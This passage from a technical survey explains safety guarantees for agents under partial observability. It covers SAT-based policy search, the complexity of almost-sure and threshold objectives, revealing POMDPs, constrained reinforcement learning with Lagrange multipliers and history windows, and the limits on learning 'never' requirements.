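The difficulty is that a model with N states can have close to 2ᴺ supports. One test problem from Junges and colleagues has 65 states and about 3 × 10¹⁷ supports.

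### Searching with a SAT solver

Junges and colleagues avoid building the belief-support MDP by using a SAT solver, a program that looks for values of true-or-false variables that satisfy a logical formula. They begin with simple policies that depend only on the latest observation. Deciding whether any such policy meets an almost-sure reach-avoid requirement is NP-complete, and SAT solvers can often handle NP-complete problems in practice.

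They build on an encoding that Chatterjee, Chmelik and Jessica Davies published in 2016. One set of variables records which actions the policy may take after each observation. Another records which states the agent can reach under that policy, and a third records how far each state is from the goal. The formula then imposes these conditions:

- The agent can reach every state in the initial support.
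- The policy allows at least one action after each observation.
- If the agent can reach a state and may take an action there, it can reach every possible successor.
- The agent can reach no unsafe state.
- Every state it can reach has a path to the goal of at most k steps.

Any solution to the formula is a policy that meets the requirement. But the user has to choose k and the amount of any extra memory in advance, and the solution covers only one initial support.

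Junges and colleagues give the example of a small maze in which three passages lead down from a corridor along the top. The goal is at the end of the middle passage, and the outer two end in traps. The agent observes only the directions in which it can move, so the three passages look the same from inside. To reach the goal, it has to go north in an outer passage but south in the middle one. A policy that uses only the latest observation therefore cannot bring the agent from an outer passage to the goal. Such a policy can bring it there from a top corner, because the agent can stay out of the outer passages.

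The method of Junges and colleagues assembles complicated policies from simple ones:

1. Find a simple policy that wins from some belief support.
2. Record the supports from which it wins, and add a "shortcut" to the model. This is an imaginary action that leads straight to the goal from those supports and to a trap from everywhere else.
3. Look for a simple policy that may use shortcuts and that wins from a support not yet covered.
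4. Repeat until the solver finds no more.

In the maze, the second search finds the policy "go north, then take the shortcut". Taking the shortcut means switching to the policy found earlier. Although each search considered only very simple policies, the combined policy uses memory, because the agent has to remember that it has switched.

The full algorithm writes the shortcuts into the formula instead of changing the model. It also replaces the step limit k with real-valued distances, which requires an SMT solver, similar to a SAT solver but able to handle arithmetic. To save space, it stores only the largest winning supports. Every nonempty subset of a winning support is also winning, because an agent with fewer possibilities to guard against can use the same policy.

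Each intermediate set of supports that the algorithm produces is correct, so a user may interrupt it at any time. The algorithm can miss supports whose winning policies need more memory than the shortcuts provide, so its failure to find a policy does not prove that none exists. Adding memory to the model lets the algorithm find these supports, but the exponential growth then returns.

Junges and colleagues tested the method on twelve instances of six grid problems, using one laptop core and a limit of 15 minutes per run. In "Rocks", the agent has to test rocks before collecting one, because some are dangerous. In "Refuel", a rover has only noisy information about its position and battery. In "Evade" and "Avoid", the robot must keep away from other agents, and in "Intercept" it has to catch one. In "Obstacle", the robot observes only whether it is in a trap or at the exit. The table gives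 the larger or more complex instance of each problem.

| Problem | States | Belief supports | Seconds to first safe policy | Seconds to finish | Winning supports found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocks | 816 | 8 × 10²⁵ | 226 | 753 | 8 × 10²⁵ |
| Refuel | 302 | 7 × 10¹⁹ | 2 | 3 | 2 × 10⁸ |
| Evade | 8,108 | 4 × 10¹¹ | 576 | 613 | 4 × 10¹¹ |
| Avoid | 13,021 | 3 × 10¹⁷ | 40 | 745 | 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Intercept | 4,705 | 3 × 10⁹ | 2 | 86 | 3 × 10⁴ |
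| Obstacle | 65 | 3 × 10¹⁷ | under 1 | 30 | 4 × 10¹⁴ |

The counts in the last column are less impressive than they look, because a single winning support of 50 states has about 10¹⁵ subsets, all of them winning. The running times are better evidence. Junges and colleagues also gave the belief-support MDP to the model checker Storm, which finds the whole winning region if it finishes. Storm finished on three of the twelve instances, in 400, 219 and 6 seconds; the new method took 19, 6 and 2 seconds on the same instances. The 2016 encoding solved eleven instances and beat the new method on "Evade" when the experimenters searched by hand for the best settings in advance, but it solved only four with fixed settings.

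The paper reports that the new method found the whole winning region on these benchmarks. A direct comparison was possible only on the three instances where Storm finished, so the claim is less certain for the harder problems.

### How hard the questions are

The exponential growth is unavoidable in the worst case. Deciding whether some policy avoids harm with probability one is EXPTIME-complete, and so is deciding whether some policy reaches a goal with probability one. An algorithm can therefore solve either problem in time exponential in the size of the model, but none can solve every instance in polynomial time.

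Chatterjee and colleagues also show that a safe policy may need an exponential amount of memory. In their example, the agent enters one of several loops at random and cannot tell which. The number of states in each loop is a different prime (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and so on). Each loop has its own numbered action, which is fatal in that loop's last state and safe everywhere else in the loops. An extra action, "reset", is safe only in a last state. Some numbered action is always safe until the step at which the agent would be in a last state whichever loop it had entered, and then it has to reset. With five loops there are only 28 loop states, but the agent must count to 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 × 11 = 2,310.

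At each step in the loops, the agent has a 50% chance of returning to the start, where it begins counting again. It needs the full count only if it stays in the loops for 2,309 steps in a row, which has a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁹⁵. An agent that could count only to 100 would be safe for any realistic length of time. It still fails the requirement, because it returns to the loops endlessly and the tiny risk on each visit makes harm certain eventually. An almost-sure requirement over an unlimited run can thus force an agent to have far more memory than it needs in practice.

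Verification becomes harder when the requirement mentions a probability strictly between zero and one. If an agent has no sensor, a deterministic policy is just a sequence of actions. Bertrand and colleagues report that even in this case, no algorithm can decide for every model whether some sequence reaches the goal with probability at least 0.9, or any other fixed threshold strictly between zero and one. The belief can store numbers with unlimited precision and each action performs a calculation on them, which is enough to imitate an arbitrary computer program. No algorithm can decide in general what such a program will eventually do.

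Asking for an approximate answer does not help either. Even if the best probability of reaching the goal is guaranteed to be either above 2/3 or below 1/3, no algorithm can always tell which, according to *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* (Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026). Chatterjee and colleagues pointed out in 2013 that limiting the agent to a finite memory also does not help, because the impossibility proofs already work with finite sequences of actions.

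Another question is whether the probability of success can come arbitrarily close to one. *Revealing POMDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) calls this "limit-sure" winning. For reaching a goal, this problem is also undecidable, meaning that no algorithm gives the right answer for every model. The table lists the results.

| Question: is there a policy that … | Difficulty | Source |
|---|---|---|
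| avoids harm with probability one? | EXPTIME-complete | Chatterjee and colleagues, 2009 |
| reaches the goal with probability one? | EXPTIME-complete | Chatterjee and colleagues, 2009 |
| does both, looking only at the latest observation? | NP-complete | Junges and colleagues |
| reaches the goal with probability above 1 − ε, for every ε > 0? | Undecidable | Asadi and colleagues |
| reaches the goal with probability at least p? | Undecidable, even approximately | Fijalkow and colleagues |
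| avoids harm with probability above 1 − ε, for every ε > 0? | EXPTIME-complete | Follows from Bertrand and colleagues |
| avoids harm with probability at least 1 − δ? | Undecidable, but an algorithm can approximate the best probability | Bertrand and colleagues |
| earns a given total reward within a fixed number of steps? | PSPACE-complete | Fijalkow and colleagues |

The last row covers thresholds for both avoiding harm and reaching a goal, because the probability of harm or success equals the expected total of a suitable cost or reward. With a fixed number of steps there are finitely many histories, so a best policy exists and an algorithm can find it. PSPACE-complete problems can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory, but every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. The result applies when the number of steps is not much larger than the size of the model.

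In the two-door example, an agent that can listen a fixed number of times does best to open the door that more of its observations favour. It succeeds with probability 0.8 after one observation, 0.896 after three and 0.942 after five. A requirement to reach the goal unharmed with probability 0.9 can therefore be met with five observations but not with three. A designer who knows how long the agent will operate can answer such questions exactly if the model is small enough.

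### Why avoiding harm is easier than reaching a goal

In the table, avoidance and reaching a goal differ in two places. Both differences arise because a policy with the lowest possible risk of harm always exists, but a policy with the highest possible chance of reaching a goal may not. Bertrand and colleagues take this result from the general theory of MDPs.

To see why a least risky policy exists, let v_T(b) be the smallest probability of harm within T steps that any policy can achieve from belief b. Treat harm as permanent, so that v_T(b) can only grow with T. It never exceeds one, so it approaches some limit v(b), and no policy can have a total risk below that limit. Because the agent has finitely many actions, the limit satisfies

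v(b) = minₐ Σₒ Pr(o | b, a) · v(b′),

where b′ is the belief after action a and observation o. Now let the agent always take an action that attains this minimum. The expected value of v then stays the same from one step to the next. But v is never smaller than the probability that harm has already happened, so the probability of harm by any given step is at most v(b). The agent's total risk is therefore exactly v(b), the lowest possible.

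It follows that if policies can make the risk arbitrarily small, some policy makes it zero. The limit-sure and almost-sure questions are therefore equivalent for avoidance, and checking the winning region answers both.

The argument fails when the objective is to reach a goal. Let w(b) be the supremum, over all policies, of the probability of reaching the goal from belief b. In the two-door example, w equals 1 at every lead, because the agent could always listen longer before opening a door. Listening keeps w at 1, while opening a door at a lead of three reduces it to 64/65. An agent that always chose the action that preserves w would listen forever and never reach the goal.

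A lead of ten brings the risk of opening a door below one in a million and takes about 17 observations on average. The reach-avoid requirement can therefore be met for every p below 1, but not for p = 1. The belief-support MDP correctly shows that it can't be met for p = 1, but a designer who relied only on that result would reject a task that the agent could complete with negligible risk.

For avoidance, Bertrand and colleagues show that if every policy has some risk of harm from a known starting state, that risk is at least ν raised to the power 2ᴺ − 1, where N is the number of states and ν is the smallest positive probability in the model. With ten states and ν = 0.1, this is 10⁻¹⁰²³. The bound is far too small to estimate the risk, but it makes an algorithm possible.

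The algorithm approximates the least possible risk to within any chosen error ε. It first computes the winning region for avoidance, then explores the belief MDP from the initial belief. It stops exploring at a belief if the agent is in some winning support with probability at least 1 − ε, and it counts the risk there as zero, which introduces an error of at most ε. From every other belief, harm occurs within a bounded number of steps with at least some fixed positive probability, whatever the agent does. So, with probability one, every run ends either in harm or in a belief where exploration stops. As the algorithm explores further, the gap between its upper and lower bounds on the risk narrows.

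Bertrand and colleagues illustrate the cut-off with a model in which the agent has only one action. The agent may be in a safe state or in one from which harm can follow, and each repeat of the same signal makes the safe state more likely. The belief in the safe state is 0.5 after one signal, 0.8 after two and 0.929 after three, but it never reaches one. With ε = 1/8, the algorithm stops after the third signal instead of running forever.

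Because the least possible risk can be approximated, the undecidability of threshold avoidance matters much less in practice. If the limit on the risk is 0.05 and the least possible risk is 0.03, an approximation to within 0.01 is enough to show that the limit can be met. The procedure gives no answer only if the least possible risk exactly equals the limit, and a designer can usually avoid that case by changing the limit slightly. This remedy doesn't work for reaching a goal, where even approximation is impossible.

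### Observations that make the problem tractable

The impossibility results concern POMDPs in general, and the models used to prove them can be highly artificial. Researchers have therefore looked for natural classes of POMDPs in which uncertainty cannot build up in the same way.

In *Revelations*, Belly, Fijalkow and colleagues (2024) introduced revealing POMDPs. In a "weakly revealing" POMDP, the agent can work out its exact state infinitely often with probability one, whatever policy it follows. A system that resets at random from time to time, and gives a distinctive signal when it does, has this property. A "strongly revealing" POMDP meets the stricter condition that whenever the environment moves to a new state, the agent has a positive probability of receiving a signal that identifies that state with certainty.

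The original motivation was richer requirements, such as "from some point on, the agent never enters state q again". The belief-support MDP can give a wrong answer for these, because a support lists the states the agent might be in but not which of them it keeps visiting. No algorithm can decide for every POMDP whether some policy satisfies such a requirement with probability 1. For strongly revealing POMDPs, Belly and colleagues proved that the belief-support MDP gives the right answer.

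Asadi and colleagues, who call the strong condition "revealing", extended the results to probabilities. For their class, an exponential-time algorithm can approximate the best probability of reaching a goal. An optimal policy always exists, so limit-sure and almost-sure winning coincide. The proof relies on the belief repeatedly collapsing to a single known state, which limits how far ahead the algorithm has to look.

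The two-door example is not revealing, because listening never identifies the hazard's side with certainty. It becomes strongly revealing if each observation also shows the true side with probability 0.1, as the keyhole did. The agent can then reach the goal with probability one by waiting until it sees the hazard, so it can meet the requirement instead of only approaching it.

In a weakly revealing model with N states, the agent may have to wait up to about 2ᴺ steps before a revelation is possible, and Belly and colleagues give an example that comes close to this bound. The weakly revealing condition also excludes any sensor whose every reading has some chance of being wrong, however small.

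Belly and colleagues found that their algorithm outperformed three standard deep reinforcement learning methods on a revealing version of the tiger problem. They trained each of the three for only 10,000 steps with default settings, so the result is weak evidence of how those methods would perform with longer training.

Fijalkow and colleagues propose a different condition, that the current state, action and observation together determine the next state. They call such POMDPs posterior-deterministic. The belief support never grows, so an agent that learns the state never loses track of it, though it may never learn it. This class does include the two-door example, since the hazard stays where it is while the agent listens. It also includes problems in which the agent sees its surroundings but does not know which of several fixed sets of rules they follow.

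For these POMDPs, an algorithm can approximate the best probability of reaching a goal as closely as the user wants. It builds a tree of beliefs and looks for sets of supports within which the agent can stay as long as it likes. The support {L, R} with the action "listen" is one of these. What matters then is whether the observations distinguish the states. If they do, as in the two-door example, the agent can become as confident as it likes before it acts. The algorithm can therefore value the belief as if the agent were about to learn the state:

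w(b) = b(L) · w(L) + b(R) · w(R) = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1

If the sensor were right only half of the time, listening would not help the agent distinguish L from R. Its belief would stay at 0.5, and it could do no better than open a door at random. In this second case, only finitely many beliefs are reachable while the agent stays in the set, and the algorithm can examine all of them.

The algorithm takes triply exponential time, and Fijalkow and colleagues do not know whether a faster one exists. An approximate value also cannot show whether any policy attains the exact value. In the two-door example, the algorithm would return a number close to 1, but showing that no policy succeeds with probability exactly 1 would require the belief-support MDP.

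The two conditions suit different systems. A robot whose wheels sometimes slip undetected is not posterior-deterministic, because the same action and observation may leave it in either of two places. It could still be revealing if it sometimes passes a landmark that identifies its position with certainty. A medical test with a known error rate, used on a patient whose condition does not change, is posterior-deterministic but not revealing. A robot that slips undetected and has only noisy sensors is neither.

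### Bounds for the general case

For POMDPs outside these classes, the model checkers PRISM and Storm both use finite approximations of the belief MDP to compute a lower and an upper bound on the best probability of reaching a goal, according to Fijalkow and colleagues. The bounds are sound, meaning the true value always lies between them.

One way to get a lower bound is to explore the belief MDP up to some limit and treat every belief beyond it as a failure. The result is the success probability of an actual policy, so the best policy does at least as well. In the two-door example, if the exploration stops at a lead of three, the best policy found opens a door at that lead, and the lower bound is 64/65.

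For an upper bound, the program can assume that the agent sees the true state once exploration reaches its limit. This gives a bound of 1 in the two-door example. In the board game from the first section, the winning chance of a player who can see the trees is likewise an upper bound for a player who cannot. A tighter method computes values at grid points in the space of beliefs and interpolates between them. The best achievable probability is a convex function of the belief, so a straight line between two correct values never falls below it.

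Suppose the requirement is to reach the goal unharmed with probability at least p. If the lower bound is at least p, the program has found a policy that meets the requirement. If the upper bound is below p, it has proved that no such policy exists. In the two-door example, the bounds of 0.985 and 1 show that a requirement of 0.95 can be met but leave 0.99 undecided. Exploring up to a lead of four raises the lower bound to 256/257, or about 0.996, which shows that 0.99 can also be met.

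If p still lies between the bounds, the user can refine the approximation and try again. In the two-door example, refinement always tightens the bounds enough to decide the question for any p below 1, but this is not guaranteed for POMDPs in general. A refinement method that always brought the two bounds together would give an algorithm for approximating the best probability, and no such algorithm can exist. Discounting would restore convergence, because events after many steps would hardly count, but it would also hide late harm, as the previous section described.

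## What constrained reinforcement learning can guarantee

All the proofs in the previous section assume a known model. A learning agent has only its experience of actions, observations, rewards and costs. Constrained reinforcement learning uses that experience to search for the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected cost stays within a budget d. Its guarantees are weaker than those proofs because they often concern an average over all of training, and they depend on assumptions about the environment that the agent's data cannot confirm.

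### Putting a price on harm

Let V_r(π) be the expected total reward of policy π and V_c(π) its expected total cost. The Lagrangian method combines the two into a single quantity:

L(π, λ) = V_r(π) − λ · (V_c(π) − d)

The number λ ≥ 0, called the multiplier, acts as a price per unit of cost. Nobody knows the right price in advance, so the algorithm alternates between two updates:

1. Keep λ fixed and change the policy to increase the expected total of r − λc, the reward minus the priced cost.
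2. Estimate V_c(π) for the new policy and replace λ with max(0, λ + η · (V_c(π) − d)), where η is a step size.

The Lagrange multiplier rises while the agent exceeds the constraint limit and falls while the agent is below it. The policy update is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, so any standard algorithm can perform it.

The two-door agent from the earlier example can listen only once and has a harm budget of 0.1. It receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and a cost of 1 for harm. After listening, it opens the more promising door with probability x and otherwise stops, so V_r = 0.8x and V_c = 0.2x. The Lagrangian is then (0.8 − 0.2λ)x + 0.1λ. When λ is below 4, the best choice is x = 1, which causes harm with probability 0.2, twice the budget. When λ is above 4, the best choice is x = 0.

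With λ starting at 0 and a step size of 1, each iteration adds 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 to λ. The agent therefore spends 40 iterations at twice its harm budget before λ reaches 4. These violations are inherent to the method because λ rises only when the agent exceeds its budget. With step size η, the excess must add up to 4/η before λ can reach 4. A larger step size shortens this phase but makes λ overshoot by more.

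After that, the Lagrange multiplier on harm hovers around 4, and the policy flips between always opening a door and never opening one. The average harm approaches 0.1, as the designer wanted, but the algorithm never produces the policy with x = 0.5. To meet the harm limit, the user has to pick one of the policies from training at random at the start of each run. Practical algorithms change the policy gradually instead of jumping to the best response, which reduces the swings.

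The method finds the right Lagrange multiplier because, in a finite MDP, expected reward and expected cost are both linear in how often the policy takes each action in each state. The constrained problem is therefore a linear program, and at the right multiplier the highest value of L equals the highest reward within the budget. Bounding the multiplier requires the Slater condition, which holds when some policy meets the budget with room to spare. If that policy's cost is at most d − ξ, the multiplier is at most the extra reward that the best policy within the budget earns over it, divided by ξ. In the example, stopping at once has zero reward and zero cost, so ξ is the whole budget of 0.1, while the best policy earns 0.4. The multiplier is therefore at most 0.4/0.1 = 4, which is its exact value.

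Achiam and colleagues introduced constrained policy optimisation in 2017 to keep the cost under control during training as well. At each update, it searches for the best small change to the policy that keeps the estimated cost within the budget. *PIGDreamer* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the first general-purpose method to guarantee that every policy during training nearly satisfies the constraint. FOCOPS followed in 2020. It first computes the best updated policy, whether or not the neural network can represent it, then fits the network to the result. A simpler approach is to add a multiplier to PPO or TRPO, two standard learning algorithms.

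The simpler approach of adding a multiplier to PPO or TRPO has worked well. Huang and colleagues list published results for all four methods on four simulated robot tasks with a cost limit of 25 per episode. PPO and TRPO with a multiplier had average costs of 26.6 and 24.9. Constrained policy optimisation averaged 28.3, and FOCOPS averaged 38.8 and reached 93.7 on one task.

### Windows of recent history as states

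When the state is hidden, an agent can naturally use its belief instead, but it needs the model to compute that belief. In *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, Zaccaria, Jordan and colleagues (2026) replace the belief with a window of recent history. To their knowledge, theirs is the first result that bounds both the lost reward and the excess cost in a constrained POMDP after a finite amount of learning.

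A window of length l contains the last l + 1 observations and the l actions between them. At each step, the newest action and observation enter the window and the oldest drop out. There are finitely many windows, so they can serve as the states of an ordinary constrained MDP, to which the Lagrangian method applies.

The analysis assigns a belief to each window by applying Bayes' rule as if the run had begun with the window's first observation. This belief ignores everything that happened earlier, so it usually differs from the true one. To limit the difference, Zaccaria and colleagues assume filter stability: the influence of the past on the belief fades at a fixed rate. Take any two histories, with beliefs b₁ and b₂, and add the same action and observation to both. The new beliefs must satisfy

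‖b₁′ − b₂′‖ ≤ (1 − κ) · ‖b₁ − b₂‖

for some constant κ between 0 and 1. The distance is total variation, half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. With κ = 0.5, each step removes at least half of the disagreement. After l steps, the window's belief is within (1 − κ)ˡ of the true one.

The bound on the cost error follows in three steps, for costs between 0 and 1 per step:

1. The expected cost of the next action differs between the two beliefs by at most 2(1 − κ)ˡ.
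2. The probabilities of the next observation also differ by at most 2(1 − κ)ˡ in total. A wrong prediction can change the future cost by at most γ/(1 − γ). Adding this to the first error gives 2(1 − κ)ˡ/(1 − γ) per step.
3. The same error can recur at every later step, with discounting, so the total is larger by another factor of 1/(1 − γ).

For any policy that uses only the window, the cost in the window model therefore differs from the cost in the real environment by at most

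δ(l) = 2(1 − κ)ˡ / (1 − γ)².

The same bound holds for rewards. Zaccaria and colleagues also show that for every policy based on the full history, there is a window-based policy whose reward and cost in the window model are within δ(l) of the full-history policy's. The best window policy is therefore not much worse than the best policy overall.

To allow for the error, the learner can tighten the budget to d − δ(l). Every policy that meets the tightened budget in the window model meets the original budget in the real environment. The Slater margin ξ must exceed 2δ(l) so that some policy can still meet the tightened budget with room to spare, because tightening uses up one δ(l) of the margin and the approximation may use up another.

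Suppose κ = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, so that a run's discounted cost can be at most 10. Then δ(l) = 200 × 0.5ˡ. A window of length 10 gives an error bound of 0.195 and one of length 11 gives 0.098, so guaranteeing an error below 0.1 requires l = 11. With two observations and three actions, there are 2¹² × 3¹¹, or about 7 × 10⁸, full windows, and the algorithm must store and update a policy for each.

### What the theorem promises

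The main theorem concerns the K policies that the algorithm produces in K iterations. Let e be the error in the estimated values, and let m = ξ − 2δ(l) be the part of the Slater margin that remains. With the tightened budget, the average cost of the K policies exceeds d by at most

2(m + 1) · e + B/√K,

where B depends on the discount factor, the budget, the margin and the number of actions. Their average reward falls short of the best possible by at most

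2δ(l) + 2δ(l) / ((1 − γ)m) + 2(m + 1) · e / ((1 − γ)m) + B′/√K,

where B′ is a similar constant.

These bounds are loose for realistic numbers. In the example with l = 11, suppose the Slater margin and the budget are both 1 and the learner knows the values exactly, so e = 0. The constant B is then about 330, and the excess cost is guaranteed to be below 0.1 only after about 11 million iterations. Even with unlimited iterations, the bound on the lost reward is 2.6 out of a maximum of 10. A window of length 16 brings that bound below 0.1, but there are about 6 × 10¹² possible windows of that length.

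The theorem also allows iterations under the budget to offset iterations over it. Zaccaria and colleagues state that the theorem guarantees nothing about any single iteration or the final policy. In the two-door example, an algorithm that alternates forever between harm probabilities of 0.2 and 0 would satisfy a guarantee of this kind.

If the learner has to estimate the values from experience, the number of steps it needs for a fixed window length grows roughly as 1/x⁴, where x is the gap between the target error and a floor set by the window's error. More data cannot lower this floor. The calculation assumes that every policy produced in training keeps visiting all the relevant windows often enough, which Zaccaria and colleagues do not prove.

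The test environment for the algorithm is a grid of 49 cells. The agent moves in the intended direction with probability 0.7 and otherwise in a random one. It does not see its position, only one of five signals: "safe", "edge", "near-hazard", "unsafe" or "goal". The signal is random one time in ten. Each step in an unsafe cell adds 1 to the cost, and each step at the goal adds 1 to the reward. The discount factor is 0.9 and the cost budget is 0.692. The table gives average results from running the policies from 10,000 iterations in the real environment. The last column is for the same algorithm without the constraint.

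| Window length l | Full windows | Reward | Cost above budget | Cost above budget, no constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 1.599 | 0.682 | 1.158 |
| 1 | 100 | 1.885 | 0.541 | 0.695 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 2.750 | 0.331 | 0.840 |
| 3 | 40,000 | 3.175 | 0.299 | 1.504 |
| 4 | 800,000 | 3.329 | 0.237 | 0.922 |

Longer windows raise reward and lower cost, as the theory predicts. For comparison, a planner that knew the model and tracked the full belief achieved a reward of 3.426 with a cost of 0.684, and the best policy for an agent that sees its position achieves a reward of 4.162 with a cost of 0.692. But even with the longest window, the learned policies' costs averaged 0.929, about a third over the budget.

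One reason is that the experimenters did not know κ, so they did not tighten the budget in these runs. Knowing κ might not have helped. With a window of length 3, the most cautious policy costs 0.475 less than the budget in the window model. Subtracting δ(3) from the budget would therefore leave a solvable problem only if κ were above 0.87, meaning that each step erased nearly nine tenths of the past's influence. When Zaccaria and colleagues tightened the budget by hand to 0.573, 0.454 and 0.336, both the cost and the reward fell.

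The multiplier's slow rise accounts for another part of the excess. With the step size in these experiments, raising the multiplier by 1 over 10,000 iterations requires an average excess of 0.093. The step sizes that the theorem prescribes raised the multiplier faster and reduced the violations further, but in runs of 1,000 iterations they changed the policy about 400 to 3,000 times more slowly, so the reward improved much more slowly.

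### Evidence that does not fade

The two-door example violates filter stability, because the hazard never moves while the agent listens. An observation from a hundred steps ago is as informative as the latest one, since each multiplies or divides the odds by four.

If "right" leads by two in one history and by one in another, the agent's beliefs that the hazard is on the left are 0.059 and 0.2, a distance of 0.141. Hearing "left" in both cases changes the beliefs to 0.2 and 0.5. This more than doubles the distance, which the assumption requires to shrink. Zaccaria and colleagues note that their results extend to a weaker condition, under which the distance only has to shrink over several steps. The example violates that condition too, because hearing "left" and then "right" returns every belief to its earlier value, so the distance never shrinks to zero under an alternating sequence.

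This failure can make a policy look safer than it is. Suppose the agent remembers only its last three observations and opens the other door once all three agree. The window model assigns a belief of 0.985 to three identical observations, which gives a risk of 1/65, or 0.015. The true risk is 0.030, because in many runs the agent has forgotten earlier observations that pointed the other way. With a harm budget of 0.02, a check using the window model would accept this policy even though it exceeds the budget. The policy still reaches the goal in 97% of runs. When filter stability fails, a window policy may still work well, but the theorem no longer bounds how far its cost can be from the estimate.

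The assumption would hold if the hazard moved. Suppose that before each observation, with probability 0.57, somebody places the hazard behind a random door. Filter stability then holds with κ = 0.5. But old evidence becomes almost useless, so the agent's belief never rises above 0.89 however long it listens, and opening a door always carries a risk of at least 0.11. The agent in the original example could reduce its risk as far as it liked by accumulating evidence, and the assumption rules out this accumulation.

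Filter stability therefore suits systems whose state changes quickly compared with how much each observation reveals, such as a robot among moving pedestrians. It does not suit medical diagnosis, where the patient's condition stays the same and the doctor wants to use every test result.

### Why "never" cannot be learned

The windows deal with the hidden state, but the need for data limits learning even when the agent sees the full state. Under a PAC guarantee, a learned policy is within ε of the best one with probability at least 1 − α over the data. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) gives the standard rate for visible states. With S states, A actions and runs of H steps, the learner needs about SAH³/ε² runs, up to logarithmic factors. This number grows without limit as the runs get longer.

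Linear temporal logic (LTL) can express requirements such as "always a" and "eventually b". In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) prove that an LTL requirement has a PAC learning algorithm that works in every environment if and only if the requirement is finitary, meaning that there is a fixed number of steps after which any run has definitely satisfied or violated it. "Stay safe for 100 steps" is finitary, but "never reach an unsafe state" is not, because a run that has been safe so far may still fail. For requirements that are not finitary, no number of samples is enough to give a PAC guarantee in every environment.

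The proof uses a transition too rare to appear in the data. Suppose an agent can choose between two buttons at every step. One button leads to a permanently safe state with probability p, the other leads to an unsafe state with probability p, and otherwise nothing happens. The agent does not know which button is which. If it always presses the right button, it never reaches the unsafe state, but if it always presses the wrong one, it eventually does with certainty. Until the agent has seen one of the two transitions, it can only guess which button is safe. The probability of seeing one in N tries is at most 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, which, for any N, can be made arbitrarily small by choosing a small enough p.

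To succeed with probability 1 − α in both versions of this environment, a learner needs at least

N ≥ log(2α) / log(1 − p)

samples. With α = 0.05, that is 229 samples if p = 0.01 and 2.3 million if p is one in a million. The learner does not know p, so it never knows whether it has sampled enough. The result holds even for a learner that can try any action in any state at will. It also covers hidden states, since an environment with visible states is a special case of a POMDP.

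Yang and colleagues checked this on several published algorithms, with p between 0.1 and 0.001. For each algorithm, the number of samples needed to find a near-optimal policy with 90% reliability rose steeply as p fell.

With a time limit of H steps, a transition with probability p occurs with probability at most Hp, so a learner that tolerates an error of ε can ignore transitions much rarer than ε/H. If three million tries cause no harm, we can be 95% confident that the probability of harm per try is at most one in a million. The risk over the next 1,000 tries is then at most about 0.001, but harm could still be certain over an unlimited number of tries.

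The winning regions of the previous section depend on the very fact that sampling cannot establish. They require the designer to know which transitions are possible, and no amount of data can distinguish a probability of zero from one that is merely tiny. "Never" therefore has to come from an assumption. Yang and colleagues describe several ways to obtain a guarantee, each of which gives up something:

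- The designer can set a time limit, which makes the requirement finitary.
- The algorithm can report whatever accuracy it has reached. In the worst case it reports ε = 1, which guarantees nothing.
- The designer can supply knowledge about the environment, such as a lower limit on all nonzero transition probabilities. If that limit is 0.001, a possible transition has only a 5% chance of staying unseen in 3,000 tries.
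- The designer can weaken the requirement, for instance by discounting late steps.

Zaccaria and colleagues use discounting, so their theorem does not contradict this one, but their budget hardly restricts late harm.

### Limiting the probability of a costly run

*Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* shows how a learner can take account of transitions it has never seen. The requirement is that a run's total discounted cost exceeds a budget d with probability at most δ. The algorithm assumes that the agent sees the state, and it works as follows:

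1. Try every action in every state n times and record the next states.
2. For each state and action, collect all the transition probabilities that are reasonably consistent with the data. These include some that give a positive probability to next states that never occurred.
3. For a given policy, work backwards from a distant final step to compute the probability that the budget runs out. At every step, use the worst transition probabilities in the collection. The calculation keeps track of the remaining budget, rounding it down at the start and rounding each cost up.
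4. Among the policies whose computed probability is below δ by a margin, choose the one with the highest estimated reward. If there are none, return "unresolved".

The computed probability is an upper bound on the true one unless the data are misleading, which is unlikely. The bound holds for all policies at once, because the collections in step 2 describe the environment rather than any one policy. The learner can therefore choose a policy after looking at the data and check it without new samples.

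Suppose there are 100 states and three actions, each action has at most two possible outcomes, and the designer accepts a 5% chance that the data are misleading. If an action has had the same outcome in 100,000 tries, the algorithm still allows for a probability of up to about 0.0002 that the other outcome occurs. If that outcome is harmful and the agent takes the action 100 times, the computed risk is about 2%. The algorithm could certify a risk limit of 5% for such a run but not a limit of zero, which is consistent with the theorem of Yang and colleagues.

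Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the number of samples needed for each state and action is

1 / ((1 − γ)³ε²) + 1 / ((1 − γ)ρ²),

where ε is the acceptable loss of reward and ρ is the safety margin of the policy that serves as the standard of comparison. The paper proves that no algorithm can do substantially better. With γ = 0.99, ε = 0.1 and ρ = 0.01, the reward term is 10⁸ and the safety term is 10⁶. Finding a nearly optimal policy thus takes far more data than certifying that it is safe.

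This guarantee covers the one policy that the algorithm returns, whereas the theorem of Zaccaria and colleagues covers only an average over training. It needs visible states, a known limit on the number of outcomes per action, and a planning program that can solve the optimisation in step 4, for which the paper does not guarantee an efficient method. The learner must also try every action in every state many times, including the harmful ones, so the algorithm suits a simulator better than a real machine. Extending the guarantee to hidden states by using windows as states would also require the certificate to allow for the window's error, which made the three-observation policy above look half as risky as it was.

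The paper's second algorithm improves a policy directly from sampled runs, without estimating the transition probabilities. It guarantees a policy that nearly satisfies the conditions for a local optimum, which may not be a nearly optimal policy. The algorithm checks each policy on separate data before accepting it.

### Learning from camera images

The theorems of the last few sections apply to finite tables of states or windows. A robot with a camera has far too many possible observations for a table, so researchers use neural networks and measure the resulting costs instead of bounding them.

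Several of these methods train a latent world model, a network that compresses the history of observations and actions into a list of numbers and learns to predict how those numbers will change. The agent uses this list in place of a belief, though nothing ensures that it contains the information a belief would. The agent then trains on sequences that the model generates. SafeDreamer (2024) combines such a model with the Lagrangian method.

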